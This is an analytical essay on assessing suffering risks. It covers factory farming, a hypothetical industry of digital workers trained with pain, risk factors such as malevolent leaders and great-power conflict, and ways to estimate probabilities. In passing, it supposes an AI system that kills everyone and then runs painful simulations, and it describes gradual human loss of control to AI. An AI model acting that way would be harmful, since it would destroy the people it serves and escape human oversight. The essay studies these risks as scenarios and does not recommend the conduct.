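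The only distinction entirely missing from all three frameworks is the kind of victim. They assume that the victims are human, whereas Baumann distinguishes s-risks that affect humans, nonhuman animals and artificial minds. Combining his categories of victim with his categories of cause gives a grid that an assessor can search in the way Avin and colleagues recommend. Some of the examples below are Baumann's and the others are hypothetical.

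| | Humans | Animals | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | An economy that runs on miserable workers | Settlers bring wildlife to new planets | Researchers simulate minds that can suffer |
| Agential | A regime punishes its enemies with extreme cruelty | Owners breed animals in order to hurt them | A sadist tortures digital people |
| Natural | A vast population suffers from an untreated disease | Wild animals live on many planets | None obvious, since somebody has to build the first one |

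Each example would count as a suffering risk only if it happened on an astronomical scale. The grid keeps the assessor from looking only at human victims or only at cruelty, but it doesn't protect against causes that nobody can imagine.

### Industrial animal farming

Factory farming is a good test case because anyone can study its causes. Baumann does not classify it as an s-risk because his definition requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. But DiGiovanni thinks the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Producers killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970, and several times as many in 2020.

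An assessor who begins with critical systems would miss the suffering of farmed animals. Farms supply food, so they are part of a critical system and not an obvious threat to one. The assessor would consider them mainly as places where a pandemic might start, and would naturally recommend more veterinary surveillance. A farm whose hens were free of infection but spent their lives in tiny cages would raise no concern.

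The analysis of spread works better. Meat, breeds, barn designs and business methods all spread through trade. This suggests ways to intervene that don't target any particular farm, such as changing the terms on which a development bank lends for new barns.

For suffering risks, the most useful part of Avin and colleagues' framework is its study of failed prevention, which needs almost no change. They look for failures by individuals, by institutions and between institutions. A shopper buying eggs may never think about how the hens live, and a government may hesitate to raise its own farmers' costs while its neighbours do nothing. Avin and colleagues also discuss the accident at Fukushima, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting nuclear technology. A ministry that both promotes meat exports and inspects farms has the same conflict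 of interest.

The product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure has a different gap, because it can miss suffering that no outside shock caused, such as that of farmed animals. Liu and colleagues hold that a vulnerability cannot turn into a catastrophe without some external input, though they allow this to be many minor, unnoticed events. Each purchase of cheap meat could then count as a tiny hazard, but this stretches the word to cover ordinary business, and a planner who looked for shocks to guard against would find none. If the planner then put zero for the hazard, the product would also be zero, however many animals were suffering.

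Vulnerability and exposure are still useful concepts if the assessor applies them to the animals. A caged hen is inherently vulnerable because she can feel pain and cannot leave. If no law protects her, that omission makes her more vulnerable. Breeders who select birds to grow so fast that their legs fail add to the birds' vulnerability through negligence at least, and people deliberately maintain the hen's legal status as property. Each of these sources of vulnerability has a different remedy. The number of animals in such conditions gives a rough measure of exposure.

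Liu and colleagues also give the example of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where the US government spent billions on rebuilding and gave residents incentives to return, although the city remained unsafe. They point out that people often have legitimate reasons of culture, history, identity or economy for living with danger. Farmers and consumers may have similar reasons for keeping their traditions, but their decisions harm hens rather than themselves.

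The defence layers fail against farming because it helps the people who run it and buy from it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect most harmful processes to stop early, because processes that hurt people "tend to be avoided and dissuaded", while helpful ones attract support and grow. This background prevention protects humans from most bad ideas, but it also makes farming grow, which increases the number of victims.

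The classification of origins also leads to the wrong remedy. Farming involves many people who foresee at least some of the harm but don't intend it, which makes it a "commons" risk. The usual solution to a commons problem is cooperation, because all the participants would be better off if they all held back. But farmers, shops and customers could cooperate perfectly and still leave hens in cages. A more promising idea from the same list is to give future generations a stronger political voice. Neither future people nor animals can vote or lobby, so a public office that represents one group could serve as a model for the other.

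Response has to come from outsiders for the same reason. People threatened by an epidemic have a strong motive to act as it gets worse, but as the meat industry grows, more people have a reason to defend it. Outsiders can act only if they find out what is happening, care about it and have some power over the industry. Blame may help, though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that it also encourages concealment. A company that expects blame, for example, has a reason to keep cameras out.

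Resilience is not a useful measure here because it concerns whether humanity would survive a global catastrophe, and the farms keep running as long as humanity survives and wants cheap meat.

### A similar industry with artificial minds

Suppose a company trains digital workers with a signal they experience as pain, because they learn faster that way. Baumann considers something like this possible because pain evolved in animals, which suggests that negative reward signals may make learning more efficient, and because sufficiently complex learners might be able to suffer. The workers sell well, and customers eventually run 10¹⁵ copies of them. Nothing breaks down, and most humans become richer.

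The analysis of critical systems still reveals no problem, but digital workers could spread much faster than farming did. A new farm needs land, feed and breeding animals, so growth takes years and people can see it happening, whereas software can move through global networks in seconds. In the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, farming grew by many moderate steps, while digital workers could grow through "leverage", a huge increase in one step. A leverage risk leaves few opportunities to respond, but blocking even one step can have a very large effect. For this industry, the obvious step to block is the release of a new design. A welfare test before release might achieve more than thousands of later inspections, if somebody knows how to test for suffering.

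The origin classes are more useful here than they were for farms. If a small group of developers doesn't know that the workers might suffer, the risk is "unseen" and the remedy is research. If millions of customers use the workers without knowing this either, the risk is "latent", as asbestos once was. Once researchers produce convincing evidence of pain, the remaining obstacle is money or indifference, and funding more research would not address it.

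Liu and colleagues' vulnerability also becomes easier to act on, although the hazard is still missing. A farmer cannot buy a hen that is unable to feel pain, but a designer might be able to build an artificial worker that is. The victim's capacity for pain would then be an engineer's decision, and a regulator could ask for a different one.

A better model for a harm with no triggering event comes from recent work on extinction and disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate pathways that run through an acute catastrophe from a gradual one in which people hand over important decisions to AI systems, lose meaningful control, and then lose any realistic way to get it back. They ask for separate evidence for each transition. The digital workers could follow a similar sequence:

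1. Painful training becomes cheaper than painless training.
2. Customers copy the workers in enormous numbers.
3. The economy comes to depend on them.
4. The people who object lose any realistic chance of changing the system.

Evidence for the first step does not establish the others. Painful training, for example, might be cheaper for a few years and then become obsolete before the economy depended on it. Each step could also look like ordinary commercial success, so an assessor shouldn't wait for a disaster.

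The formula for the defence layers needs a similar repair. Its first two factors carry over: let *c* be the chance that such workers go on sale, and *g* the chance that they then spread to an astronomical scale. The third factor, the chance that humanity fails to survive, does not describe how the suffering ends. The assessor should replace it with the expected duration of the industry. If there is a constant chance *h* each year that somebody ends it, the expected duration is 1/*h* years. With *N* minds running at a time,

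expected mind-years of suffering = *c* × *g* × *N* × 1/*h*

With hypothetical values of 0.2 for *c*, 0.1 for *g*, 10¹⁵ for *N* and 0.001 for *h*, the industry lasts a thousand years on average and the result is 2 × 10¹⁶ mind-years. Doubling *h*, the yearly chance of abolition, halves this total, as does halving *c* or *g*, so the advice to look for the easiest halving still applies. Shelters and food stores don't appear in the formula. They would save people, who might then free the minds or keep using them.

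A constant chance of abolition is the least realistic assumption here. Reform may be fairly easy in the first decade and nearly impossible once every company depends on the workers. Suppose there is a 99% chance that *h* stays at 0.001 and a 1% chance that the industry is so entrenched from the start that *h* is only one in a million. The expected duration rises from 1,000 years to about 11,000, and the 1% chance of entrenchment accounts for roughly 10,000 of those years. An assessor with these numbers should spend most of their time on the fourth step of the sequence, even though it is the least likely.

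## Using risk factors instead of single scenarios

A detailed analysis of one scenario, such as the industry of digital workers, is useful only if something like that scenario occurs. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), Baumann sets aside individual scenarios as highly speculative and instead examines risk factors, an idea he borrowed from disaster planning. Poor governance, for instance, can slow the response to a disaster and so increase the damage, even though it does not cause any particular disaster.

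*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes a similar shift among existential risk researchers, away from single catastrophic events and towards interactions between ordinary weaknesses in social and political systems.

Focusing on risk factors can help reduce risks that no one has yet identified. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord points out that nuclear weapons existed from 1945 but nobody thought of nuclear winter until 1982 or 1983. Anyone who eased tension between the superpowers in the 1950s was therefore reducing the risk of nuclear winter decades before it was described.

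Suppose there are 100 possible catastrophes, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and that one factor has doubled the chance of 60 of them. Ruling out a single catastrophe removes 0.01 percentage points of risk, while eliminating the factor removes 0.3. But a broad factor may also be much harder to change. Ord thinks better education probably lowers existential risk, but he worries that people who care about existential risk will drift into such widely supported causes instead of working on neglected risks.

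### Measuring a factor

In *The Precipice*, Ord measures a factor by how much the probability of existential catastrophe changes as the factor moves between its minimum, present and maximum levels. Writing *P* for that probability,

contribution today = *P*(now) − *P*(min)

room to get worse = *P*(max) − *P*(now)

Suppose the probability of catastrophe this century is 10% with no hostility between great powers, 12% with today's hostility and 30% with the worst hostility possible. Hostility contributes two percentage points today but could add another 18. Preventing hostility from worsening may therefore matter more than reducing it, depending on how likely each change is. With a protective factor, the probability of catastrophe falls as the factor increases.

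Ord estimates that existential risk over the next century would fall by about a tenth if great powers were certain not to go to war with each other. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, the possibility of such a war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. This lets him compare a risk factor directly with a risk. He considers the risk from asteroids far lower than 1%, and complains that effective altruists admire people who work on asteroids more than people who work on relations between China and America. He puts climate change at about 0.1% as a direct existential risk, and very roughly between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor.

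The formula counts only what a factor causes, so Greaves's distinction between causing a loss and revealing one matters here too. Ord makes a similar distinction about climate change in a later update to his book, where he says that action on emissions reduced the risk, while evidence that temperatures respond less strongly to emissions than feared only showed that the risk had been lower all along. A condition that merely accompanies danger may help an assessor predict a catastrophe, but removing it would not prevent one.

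For s-risks, expected suffering takes the place of probability. If *S* is expected suffering at each level of the factor, then

contribution today = *S*(now) − *S*(min)

Whether something counts as a risk factor can depend on whether it is judged by probability or by expected suffering. Suppose a civilisation splits into many independent states. The chance that at least one of them causes an s-risk rises from 1% to 3%, but the amount of suffering if that happens falls from 10,000 units to 1,000 because no state controls everything. The split is a risk factor when judged by probability but a protective factor when judged by expected suffering, which falls from 100 units to 30.

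The change has drawbacks. The assessor must estimate severity as well as probability, and because severity has no upper limit, one badly wrong guess about an extreme outcome can determine the whole ranking. The assessor also can no longer make Ord's comparison in percentage points, because units of suffering have no meaning until someone decides how to weigh a short agony against a long discomfort.

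If extinction would end all suffering, anything that helps humanity survive may increase expected suffering. A vaccine against the deadliest possible virus could then count as a risk factor, a label that gives an assessor very little information about the vaccine. It is clearer to estimate how a factor changes expected suffering if some civilisation survives, and to record its effect on extinction separately.

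### Baumann's four factors

**Advanced technology** makes astronomical suffering possible, for example through space settlement or simulated minds. Baumann does not think technology is bad in itself, since it also has great potential benefits. He compares it to Bostrom's urn of inventions, in which a few black balls stand for technologies that make mass destruction easy. Some technologies might similarly make mass suffering easy, or give people new reasons to cause it.

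**Too little effort at prevention** can have three causes, which call for different remedies. People may not know about an s-risk until it is too late to stop, in which case research and warnings could help. They may know about it but fear losing a race if they slow down to take precautions, in which case they would need an agreement with their rivals. Or they may know about it and be able to prevent it but not care, especially if the victims are animals or artificial minds, and more research would do little to change that.

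**Weak security and law enforcement** leave nobody able to stop people who want to cause harm. The extreme case is a breakdown of the rule of law, but Baumann also worries about a society that has working courts and police but still cannot detect or intercept a dangerous group in time. He doubts that anyone yet knows how to police a world full of powerful autonomous AI agents. This factor would matter less if a single agent controlled everything, though the outcome would then depend on that agent's values.

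**Polarised values** are dangerous when groups want very different things and have no sympathy for each other's views. Powerful groups may then ignore other people's moral concerns, and even a measure against suffering that requires little sacrifice may fail because the groups can't negotiate a compromise. Conflicts are also more likely to escalate, and a wider range of values makes it more likely that someone values cruelty or revenge. Differences alone need not have these effects, because groups that are unsure of their own moral views may tolerate each other.

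Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society can partly compensate for one failing if the rest of it works well. For example, if few people care about suffering but politics produces fair compromises, those few may still obtain cheap protections, much as better stunning methods reduce the pain of slaughter.

The argument is plausible, but it treats technology as one factor among four, when it works more like a limit on how much suffering a society can cause. A poor, polarised and lawless society confined to Earth could be terrible and still fall far short of an s-risk. With advanced technology, the limit may be trillions of times higher, and the other three factors help determine how close the society comes to it. "More than four times" could therefore be a huge understatement.

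### Malevolent leaders

Cruel people with power could worsen several of these factors at once. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) uses "malevolent" for people who score very highly on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. All four exist to some degree in the general population. Mild sadism, such as enjoying a political opponent's embarrassing mishap, is common, but very few people would enjoy watching torture.

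Althaus and Baumann's main examples of malevolent people are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that such people often seek power and may be good at getting it. Once in power, malevolent people are more likely to take reckless risks and make threats, and less likely to bargain peacefully. They may also start wars and undermine the institutions that would otherwise restrain them. In the worst case, a sadistic dictator could use advanced technology to live forever and rule everyone permanently. That would be both an existential catastrophe and a serious s-risk, because nobody could restrain the dictator. An EA Forum entry therefore suggests treating malevolence as a risk factor instead of a distinct kind of risk.

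Althaus and Baumann describe the historical evidence connecting malevolent leaders to the broader risk factors as "fairly weak". Political instability or extremist ideology may explain much of what happened under these dictators, and historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. But they also point to autocrats such as Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in similar systems and did far less harm, and cite a study finding that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. It is therefore reasonable to believe that a leader's character matters, though we can't tell from this evidence how much.

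These traits are hard to measure in practice. Most tests rely on interviews or questionnaires, so an intelligent person can lie. Much of what psychologists know about psychopaths also comes from prisoners, who are often impulsive, while the most dangerous leaders may have excellent self-control and no criminal record. Althaus and Baumann recommend developing tests that are hard to manipulate, perhaps by asking a candidate's former colleagues. Measurement has remained a concern, and the posts listed under the EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* include *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*.

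### When two factors meet

A hypothetical example shows what compounding does to priorities. The table gives expected suffering, in arbitrary units, with and without two factors.

| | No malevolent rule | Malevolent rule |
|---|---|---|
| **No conflict** | 1 | 4 |
| **Conflict** | 3 | 20 |

From a baseline of 1 unit of suffering, conflict alone adds 2 units and malevolent rule alone adds 3, so both together would produce 6 if their effects added up. If conflict always tripled the suffering and malevolent rule always quadrupled it, the result would be 12. The actual figure is 20, so the two factors worsen each other's effects by more than multiplication alone would predict.

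Removing conflict is worth 16 units under malevolent rule but only 2 units otherwise, so an assessor who studied conflict only in well-governed countries would underestimate its importance under malevolent rule by a factor of eight. Removing malevolent rule is worth 17 units during a conflict and 3 without one. In the worst cell, where both factors are present, the two contributions add up to 33 units, although the total suffering is only 20. Removing either factor also removes the extra harm from their interaction, so adding the two benefits counts that harm twice. Ord makes the same point about existential risk factors, whose contributions overlap and need not sum to the total.

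It also matters how often the factors occur together. Suppose conflict has a 20% chance and malevolent rule a 10% chance. If they are independent, expected suffering is 1.98. If malevolent rule always leads to conflict, expected suffering rises to 3.1, even though neither factor has become more likely. This makes Althaus and Baumann's claim that malevolent leaders cause wars more important, because it implies that the two factors coincide more often than they would by chance.

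In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord is sceptical of "double catastrophes". Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding, so he finds it hard to construct a case where the combination adds much risk, unless the events are strongly correlated. He is open to somebody producing a better case.

His scepticism is less persuasive for s-risks. A combination of events with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring can add at most 1 in 10,000 to the probability of extinction, but its contribution to expected suffering has no such limit. If either event alone causes one unit of suffering and both together cause a million, the combination accounts for nearly all of the expected suffering. However, the assessor would need a good argument for a figure as high as a million, and Baumann's reasons for expecting compounding do not justify one.

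### Staying away from the worst outcomes

In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding (2022) turns risk factors into a general strategy, which he calls the bounding approach. He imagines humanity in a landscape with many dimensions, each representing a different kind of worst-case risk. Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous regions are, so the aim is to build a protective wall at a safe distance from them and have each generation improve it. Some policies would help against many risks, so a government could adopt them without knowing which risk is most serious.

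Vinding expects most future suffering to occur in a fairly narrow range of very bad outcomes, perhaps the worst 10%. He compares this with wars and natural disasters, where a few extreme events have caused most of the deaths. But he warns against concentrating on one especially vivid scenario or ignoring suffering that people could relieve cheaply today.

Because future suffering is hard to measure, he judges policies by proxies that are easier to observe. Risk factors serve as negative proxies and protective factors as positive ones. His main positive proxies are cooperation, concern for all sentient beings, and the knowledge and resources to reduce suffering. He thinks preventing values from getting worse may be even more important than improving them. Most people already lean slightly towards reducing suffering and very few want to increase it, so it would be a disaster if too many people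 moved from the first group to the second.

Vinding suggests judging a policy by its combined score on these proxies, at least as a first approximation. This is easy to do, but adding up scores leaves out the interaction in the table above. A policy that reduces conflict would score the same under a malevolent ruler as under a decent one, although it is worth eight times as much under the malevolent one.

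In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival builds on Vinding's idea by recommending "common-ground" proxies, aims that also appeal to people with other priorities. More cooperation, for example, could reduce both extinction risks and s-risks. A constructive project with measurable progress is also easier to stay motivated by and to share with others than s-risk reduction itself, which is abstract and endless, and whose success may be invisible. But people may start pursuing the proxy for its own sake. An organisation that measured cooperation by the number of treaties signed, for instance, might produce many treaties that were useless.

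Ajantaival also argues that because risk factors compound, the best strategy is probably to keep all of them at relatively safe levels instead of trying to eliminate any particular one. The recommendation may be sensible, but it does not follow from compounding. To see why, let *c* be the level of conflict and *m* the level of malevolent rule, each between 0 and 1. The simplest formula that matches the four figures in the table is

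expected suffering = 1 + 2*c* + 3*m* + 14*cm*

With both factors at their maximum, the total is 20. Halving both reduces it to 7, but eliminating conflict reduces it to 4 and eliminating malevolent rule to 3. If halving both takes the same effort as eliminating one, elimination is better because the factors interact strongly. When two factors are dangerous mainly in combination, removing either one prevents most of the harm.

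The case for reducing several factors moderately, rather than concentrating on one, needs a further assumption, such as that each factor gets harder to reduce. Suppose removing the first half of either factor takes 1 unit of effort and removing the second half takes 4. With 2 units, an assessor can halve both factors and reduce expected suffering to 7, while putting both units into one factor would leave expected suffering above 9. Harm might also grow faster as a single factor worsens, for example if moderate polarisation is almost harmless but extreme polarisation is deadly. If nobody knows which factors matter most, working on several also reduces the risk of neglecting an important one.

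Eliminating a risk factor may also create new dangers. A government could probably end all visible polarisation only through censorship, and perfect law enforcement might require constant surveillance. These are good reasons to keep some factors moderate, but each factor needs its own argument, because there is no need to preserve a moderate level of others, such as sadism among heads of government.

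### Effects on both risks

Conflict between great powers probably raises both extinction risk and s-risk. The most detailed estimate for existential risk is in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from great-power war before 2100 at 1–2%. Over 99% of this risk comes from future weapons, mostly ones that nobody has invented yet. If such weapons exist, the model gives a 30–70% chance that somebody deploys them during a war, compared with 5–30% without a war.

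The total is close to Ord's estimate, but poppinfresh knew Ord's book and chose the inputs by judgement, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation. Several of the academics consulted disliked the model because it leaves out feedback loops and important actors such as rogue states. It also covers war better than tension without war, whose effect poppinfresh considered too uncertain to include. Tension could also reduce some risks, because rivals may invest in defences that also prevent accidents, and a divided world is less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere.

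There is no comparable model for s-risks. The claim that conflict raises them rests on arguments such as Vinding's, that large conflicts can cause vast suffering directly and also use up resources that could have relieved suffering. Malevolent leadership, arms races and a habit of ignoring distant risks plausibly raise both s-risks and existential risks, but the support for this is also mostly argument.

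Other factors may push the two risks in opposite directions:

- **Space settlement** could protect humanity from a disaster on Earth, but it also greatly increases the number of beings who might suffer.
- **Economic stagnation** is on Ord's list of stressors that probably increase existential risk. It could also delay the technologies that s-risks require, and might even reduce extinction risk by delaying dangerous weapons.
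- **Strong military defences** make a surprise attack less attractive, which should reduce the danger of a devastating war. But Baumann thinks they may be worse for s-risks than strong offensive weapons, because nobody can deter or stop a ruler who tortures people inside an impregnable territory. Vast distances between galaxies might provide such protection naturally.

The evidence for these opposite effects is even weaker, since it consists of possible mechanisms and no measurements. The defence example also depends on who has the defences, because strong defences would protect a peaceful society from a cruel neighbour.

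The same factor can reduce some s-risks and increase others. More compassion should reduce suffering that comes from indifference, but Baumann says it may increase agential s-risks. A likely mechanism is blackmail, since threats to hurt distant victims work better on someone who cares about them. Vinding and Baumann also seem to disagree about how much the order in which technologies arrive matters. Vinding wants beneficial insights to advance ahead of harmful technologies, while Baumann says the order matters mainly for existential risk, because a technologically mature civilisation would have every possible technology anyway. Both are partly right if early wisdom influences which values that civilisation ends up with.

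### Choosing factors by intuition

An objection to all of this is that researchers choose the factors by intuition. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, an unsigned set of discussion notes, asks whether anyone can identify and rank risk factors reliably. Ord suggests looking for stressors on humanity or on its ability to make good decisions. The notes question whether this is easy, and ask how anyone could estimate causal effects on events with little or no precedent. For example, it is open to dispute whether economic stagnation raises or lowers extinction risk.

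Vinding concedes that his proxies are imperfect and probably not the best available, but argues that they are more useful than simply asking how a policy affects suffering. This is a fair defence against someone who has no better method, but it gives no reason to trust a particular ranking.

Another reply is to write the intuitions down as numbers, as poppinfresh did. This shows which guesses matter, though it cannot make them reliable. Almost all the risk in poppinfresh's model comes from future weapons, so a critic can ignore the figures for a totalitarian victory and concentrate on those for weapons.

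Ajantaival responds by favouring proxies that look good from many perspectives. Agreement between people with different values is some evidence that a factor matters. The s-risk literature provides less of this evidence than the number of publications suggests, because Baumann wrote the main essay on factors and co-wrote the paper on malevolence, Vinding drew on both, and Ajantaival drew on Baumann and Vinding. Independent support would have to come from elsewhere, such as from political scientists who study how leaders' personalities affect wars. Their research can test whether malevolent leaders cause more conflict today, but not whether more conflict today leads to an s-risk centuries later.

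## Estimating how likely it is

Comparing an s-risk with extinction requires a probability for each, but neither has ever happened. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of catastrophes and evaluated ten methods of producing such figures. They rated each method for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility (how easily a small research group could use it) and usefulness to policymakers. The table below gives two of these ratings for each method, along with a judgement of what the method can do for s-risks.

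| Method | Rigour | Accessibility | Use for s-risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | High | Almost none |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | High | Smaller precedents only |
| Fault trees | Medium | Medium | Laying out the steps of a scenario |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | Low | Scenarios whose steps depend on each other |
| Adapting large existing models | High | Very low | None until somebody builds a suitable model |
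| Individual judgement | Low to medium | High | A starting point for criticism |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Medium | Showing how much experts disagree |
| Weighting the better forecasters | Low to medium | Low | Weak, because nobody has a track record |
| Structured discussion among experts | High to medium | Low | Probably the best available source of a figure |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Medium | Early warning signs only |

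Baum (2020) replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that an estimate of probability must account for severity. For s-risks, this means choosing a threshold first, since a future may meet the historical threshold but not the relative one. Baum also wants analysts to design their estimates to support decisions. If a foundation would fund the same research whether the chance of an s-risk was 0.5% or 5%, it doesn't need to know which figure is right.

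### The survival record

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if natural disasters often wiped out species like ours. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this fact to put a limit on natural extinction risk. If the yearly extinction rate *μ* is constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is

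*P*(survival) = *e*^(−*μt*)

Suppose we rule out any rate that would have given our ancestors less than a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Then *e*^(−200,000*μ*) must be at least 0.1, so 200,000*μ* can be at most ln 10, or about 2.3. This limits *μ* to about 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 a year. To be almost certain, we can rule out only rates that would have made that chance less than one in a million, which gives a limit of about 1 in 14,000 a year. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the first limit tenfold, to 1 in 870,000 a year.

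The 10% is the chance of our survival if the rate is as high as the limit. The chance that the true rate is higher than the limit is a separate figure, which also depends on how plausible each rate seemed beforehand.

This method covers undiscovered natural dangers, which would be missing from a list of known ones such as asteroids and volcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the result against other evidence. Their highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well within the limit, and the fossil record contains only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

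But the limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or become smaller. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit.

For s-risks that depend on new technology, the record sets no upper limit on the rate. Nobody has yet been able to run trillions of digital minds, so *t* is zero and *e*^(−*μt*) equals 1 whatever the value of *μ*. Evidence would also accumulate slowly once the technology existed. After ten years without an s-risk, the 10% test would rule out only rates above 23% a year, and after a century only those above 2.3%. These figures also assume a constant rate, but the danger may be concentrated in a few decisions that lead to lock-in.

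A possible exception is a danger from outside, such as a hostile civilisation from another star, which could have reached Earth at any time in the past. None has, which is some evidence that such arrivals are rare, but not evidence about suffering elsewhere in the universe. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists as an open question how much we should worry about failing to prevent s-risks caused by extraterrestrials.

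The survival record is more useful for a different part of the calculation. Most s-risks require a technological civilisation to last long enough to cause one, so

*P*(s-risk) = *P*(civilisation lasts) × *P*(s-risk, if it lasts)

If natural disasters have at most a 1 in 87,000 chance of ending humanity each year, they have at most an 11% chance of doing so in the next 10,000 years. They therefore reduce the first factor, the chance that civilisation survives, very little, though human-made disasters might reduce it much more. If two assessors agree on how dangerous a surviving civilisation would be and both put the second factor at 5%, but one puts the first factor at 80% and the other at 60%, their overall estimates are 4% and 3%. These estimates differ only because the assessors disagree about whether civilisation will survive.

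### What survivors cannot observe

The survival record may also be misleading, because only survivors can consult it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate the likelihood of any catastrophe that tends to leave no observers.

Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption. Intelligent life eventually appears on every planet without an eruption, but on only a tenth of those with one. That leaves 500 inhabited planets that had no eruption and 50 that had one. Only 9% of the inhabited planets have had an eruption, so geologists who estimated the risk from those planets' histories would greatly underestimate it.

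Observers may also be bound to find that a past catastrophe was of a particular size. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) gives the example of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have led to the extinction that allowed humans to evolve when they did, so human geologists could hardly have found a much larger or smaller one.

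Some writers dispute the anthropic shadow. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the simple approach of using past frequencies is probably fine, though its author admits that many clever people disagree. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas argues that the case for a bias neglects a base rate.

A second group of 1,000 planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 10%, helps to explain the objection. Of these, 910 become inhabited, and 900 of the inhabited ones have had no eruption. Suppose a geologist who doesn't know which group her planet belongs to finds no trace of an eruption. Her finding barely distinguishes between the groups, since 91% of inhabited planets in the dangerous group and 99% in the safe group have the same history, but the safe group also has many more inhabited planets. Of the 1,400 inhabited planets with no eruption,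 500 are in the dangerous group, so she should give her planet a 36% chance of being dangerous. She would get the same answer by ignoring the shadow and comparing a 50% chance of no eruption with a 90% chance.

The remaining disagreement is about whether she may treat her own existence as evidence. If she doesn't, and starts by thinking the two groups equally likely, her estimate only falls from 50% to 48%. Thomas's side seems to have the better argument, because life is more likely to appear on a safe planet. But philosophers haven't agreed on a rule for learning from facts that nobody could have observed to be otherwise.

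Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limit by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its past. In their simplest model, a species gains this ability by chance at a constant rate, and correcting for the bias changes the limit by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very common, any species that developed science would have done so quickly, so its scientists would find that their species had a short history. The limit fails only if early science is almost impossible. The researchers consider this implausible, partly because some African communities had art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

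Assessing s-risks usually doesn't require resolving this dispute. A regime that tortured billions of people would still leave victims and guards who could record it. The main exception is an s-risk that begins with human extinction. If an AI system killed everyone and then ran painful simulations, no humans would be left to find that event in their past.

The record of suffering also has a more ordinary bias, because the people who kept records often had no interest in the victims. Egg producers, for example, count eggs more carefully than hens' injuries. Better observation can correct this bias, unlike the one caused by catastrophes that leave no observers.

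The doomsday argument is also based on our position among observers, but it needs no evidence about particular dangers. If the total number of humans will eventually be enormous, we are surprisingly early, so on this argument a smaller total and an earlier end are more likely. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this reasoning to put the annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, or about 18% a century. Beard and colleagues found versions with very different results, including one that gives less than a 2.5% chance of humanity ending within the next 5,100 years.

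Anyone who accepts the argument should consider a galaxy full of suffering extremely unlikely, and a happy galaxy just as unlikely. If there will be 10³⁵ beings like us, the chance of being among the first 10¹¹, as we are, is 10⁻²⁴. But it is unclear whether simulated animals count as "beings like us", since they could never wonder about their place in history. Beard and colleagues would use such arguments at most to choose a starting probability before looking at evidence. For s-risks, even this seems to give the arguments too much weight, because the answer depends on which minds we decide to count.

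### Slavery, genocide and animal farming

No catastrophe on the scale of an s-risk has happened, but smaller ones of a similar kind have. 80,000 Hours mentions slavery and factory farming as precedents, and genocide is another. These show that large groups of people have repeatedly imposed extreme suffering on others who had little power to resist. Daniel adds that neither factory farming nor most wars began with evil intent, so the rarity of sadists is not very reassuring.

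Turning these precedents into a probability is much harder. An assessor who starts from three famous horrors has picked them because they happened. Estimating how often such things happen also requires the cases in which a society could have profited from mass suffering but refused. If there were only three opportunities in total, disaster would look almost inevitable, but if there were sixty, the rate would be 5%. Nobody has a complete list of opportunities, and it is unclear how to count them. Slavery might be one case, or a separate case in every society that permitted it.

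Near misses could provide some of the missing information. In an example from Beard and colleagues, there is a 0.4% chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size will hit Earth. A hundred years of records would have a 67% chance of showing no impact, but astronomers can learn more by also counting the asteroids that passed close by. For s-risks, a near miss might be a cruel industry that reformers stopped just before it became profitable. Historians could search for such cases, though they would often have to guess how large the industry would have become.

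The three precedents also suggest different futures. Enslaved people could escape, rebel and describe what had happened to them, and governments eventually abolished legal slavery almost everywhere. Genocides have sometimes ended because an army defeated the perpetrators. Farmed animals cannot testify or organise, and animal farming has grown enormously over the past half-century. If the first artificial minds are what Daniel calls "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language, animal farming seems the closest precedent. If they can argue for their own freedom, slavery may be closer, although their owners might dismiss the arguments as mere output.

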